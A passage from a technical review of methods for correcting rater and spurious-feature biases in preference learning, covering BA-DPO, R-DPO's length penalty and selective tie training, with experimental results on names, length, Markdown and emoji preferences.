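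The paper also surveys 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of the five the evidence comes from the re-tests. In another 12, the quality of the trained or selected responses rose, but the works did not report what happened to a stated list of other behaviours. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of those responses. None of the 30 measured confidence in the responses resulting from the correction. The survey therefore shows that nobody looked for the kind of side effect that appeared in the GRPO experiment, not that the corrections failed.

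### Modelling the raters' biases

A developer can also correct the way in which training learns from people's choices, instead of adjusting a finished reward. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extend DPO with a parameter θ for each rater that represents a bias towards some declared attribute, such as length. If δ is 1 for responses with the attribute and 0 for the others, the model of rater k's choices becomes

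P(k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ · (δ(A) − δ(B))).

If a rater is biased towards long answers, the policy learns less when the rater chooses the longer answer, because the bias explains part of the choice, and more when the rater chooses the shorter one. If both answers are long or both are short, the term that corrects for the bias disappears and the update is the same as in DPO.

A developer cannot tell from people's choices how much of a shared preference is bias, because raising every rater's θ by one point and lowering the reward of every response with the attribute by one point leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the data determine the differences between raters but not their average bias. The developer therefore has to decide how common the attribute should be in the model's answers. By default, training starts with every θ at zero. In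 Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, training then attributed most of the shared preference to the θ parameters, which kept the attribute close to its original frequency.

They first tested the method on planted biases. They signed each response in a public dataset with a first name that Americans associate with a gender and a race, and simulated 60 raters who on average favoured women's names and Black-coded names. They then tested it on MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgements by 227 real raters, with length as the declared attribute. The table gives results for the version with one shared θ per attribute, which did about as well as the version with one θ per rater.

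| Measure | Model | Before | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a woman's name | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Probability of a Black-coded name | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |
| Mean length in tokens | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 288.6 | 384.5 | 341.3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 309.7 | 378.2 | 343.9 |

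BA-DPO prevented most of the shift in names but only about half of the growth in length. Some of the remaining growth may be legitimate, since people may prefer a longer answer for the information it contains. A signature adds no such information, so it is an easier test.

The penalty algebra also applies to BA-DPO, whose policy in the ideal case is the DPO policy with the average θ subtracted from the reward of each response that has the attribute. Correcting for length this way could therefore also raise confidence. Ferrara and colleagues did not test for that. They measured names, length and Markdown formatting, along with a reward model's rating of quality. When they declared only one of the two name attributes, the correction removed only part of the bias in that attribute, and the bias in the other remained.

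Ferrara and colleagues found a second example of possible substitution when they tested R-DPO, an older method from Park and colleagues that adds a length penalty to DPO. At its published strength, R-DPO cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half their original length. The share of answers with Markdown, adjusted for length, rose to 70%, compared with 58% before training and 62% with ordinary DPO. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the pressure on length had moved to Markdown, but they also describe the policy as having collapsed, so general damage to the model is another possible explanation. At a quarter of that strength, R-DPO removed 77% of the added length, and the adjusted Markdown share was 63%, indistinguishable from that of ordinary DPO.

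### Training on ties

Another approach adds training examples that teach the model to be indifferent to spurious features. These examples, called ties, are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in such features, with one response labelled the winner at random. An earlier paper by Moya and others showed that adding ties to DPO reduces a model's reliance on spurious features, while collecting more ordinary comparisons of the same kind does not. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines which ties help most.

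A tie's effect on the policy depends on the margin m, the difference between the implicit rewards that the policy gives the two responses. In a simplified model, the strength of this effect is proportional to tanh(m/2), so it is zero when the two rewards are equal, grows with the margin and then levels off. Moya and colleagues therefore train a policy with ordinary DPO, compute its margin on each candidate tie and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction.

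A tie can also increase total reliance on spurious features, because it pushes against one combination of them and DPO then readjusts the weights on all the others. Moya and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of each tie. In simulations, the formula correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8% of ties, including every tie it predicted would increase this reliance.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two artificial tasks. In one, it had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined most of a hotel's value. Seven other details, such as the building's age, were associated with better hotels in the training data and worse ones in the test. In the other task, the safe response was always right, but it usually contained more emojis than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties chosen by margin, the model preferred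 the right option 92.1% of the time on hotels and 68.4% on emojis. With 500 randomly chosen ties, the figures were 74.6% and 59.3%.

Moya and colleagues measured which of two given responses the model favoured, not what it wrote, and they did not test length, hedging or sycophancy. The difference matters for spillover because preference training would still make emojis more common if the model's safe answers happened to contain more of them, even though training on ties leaves emojis unscored by teaching the policy to give them no credit in themselves.
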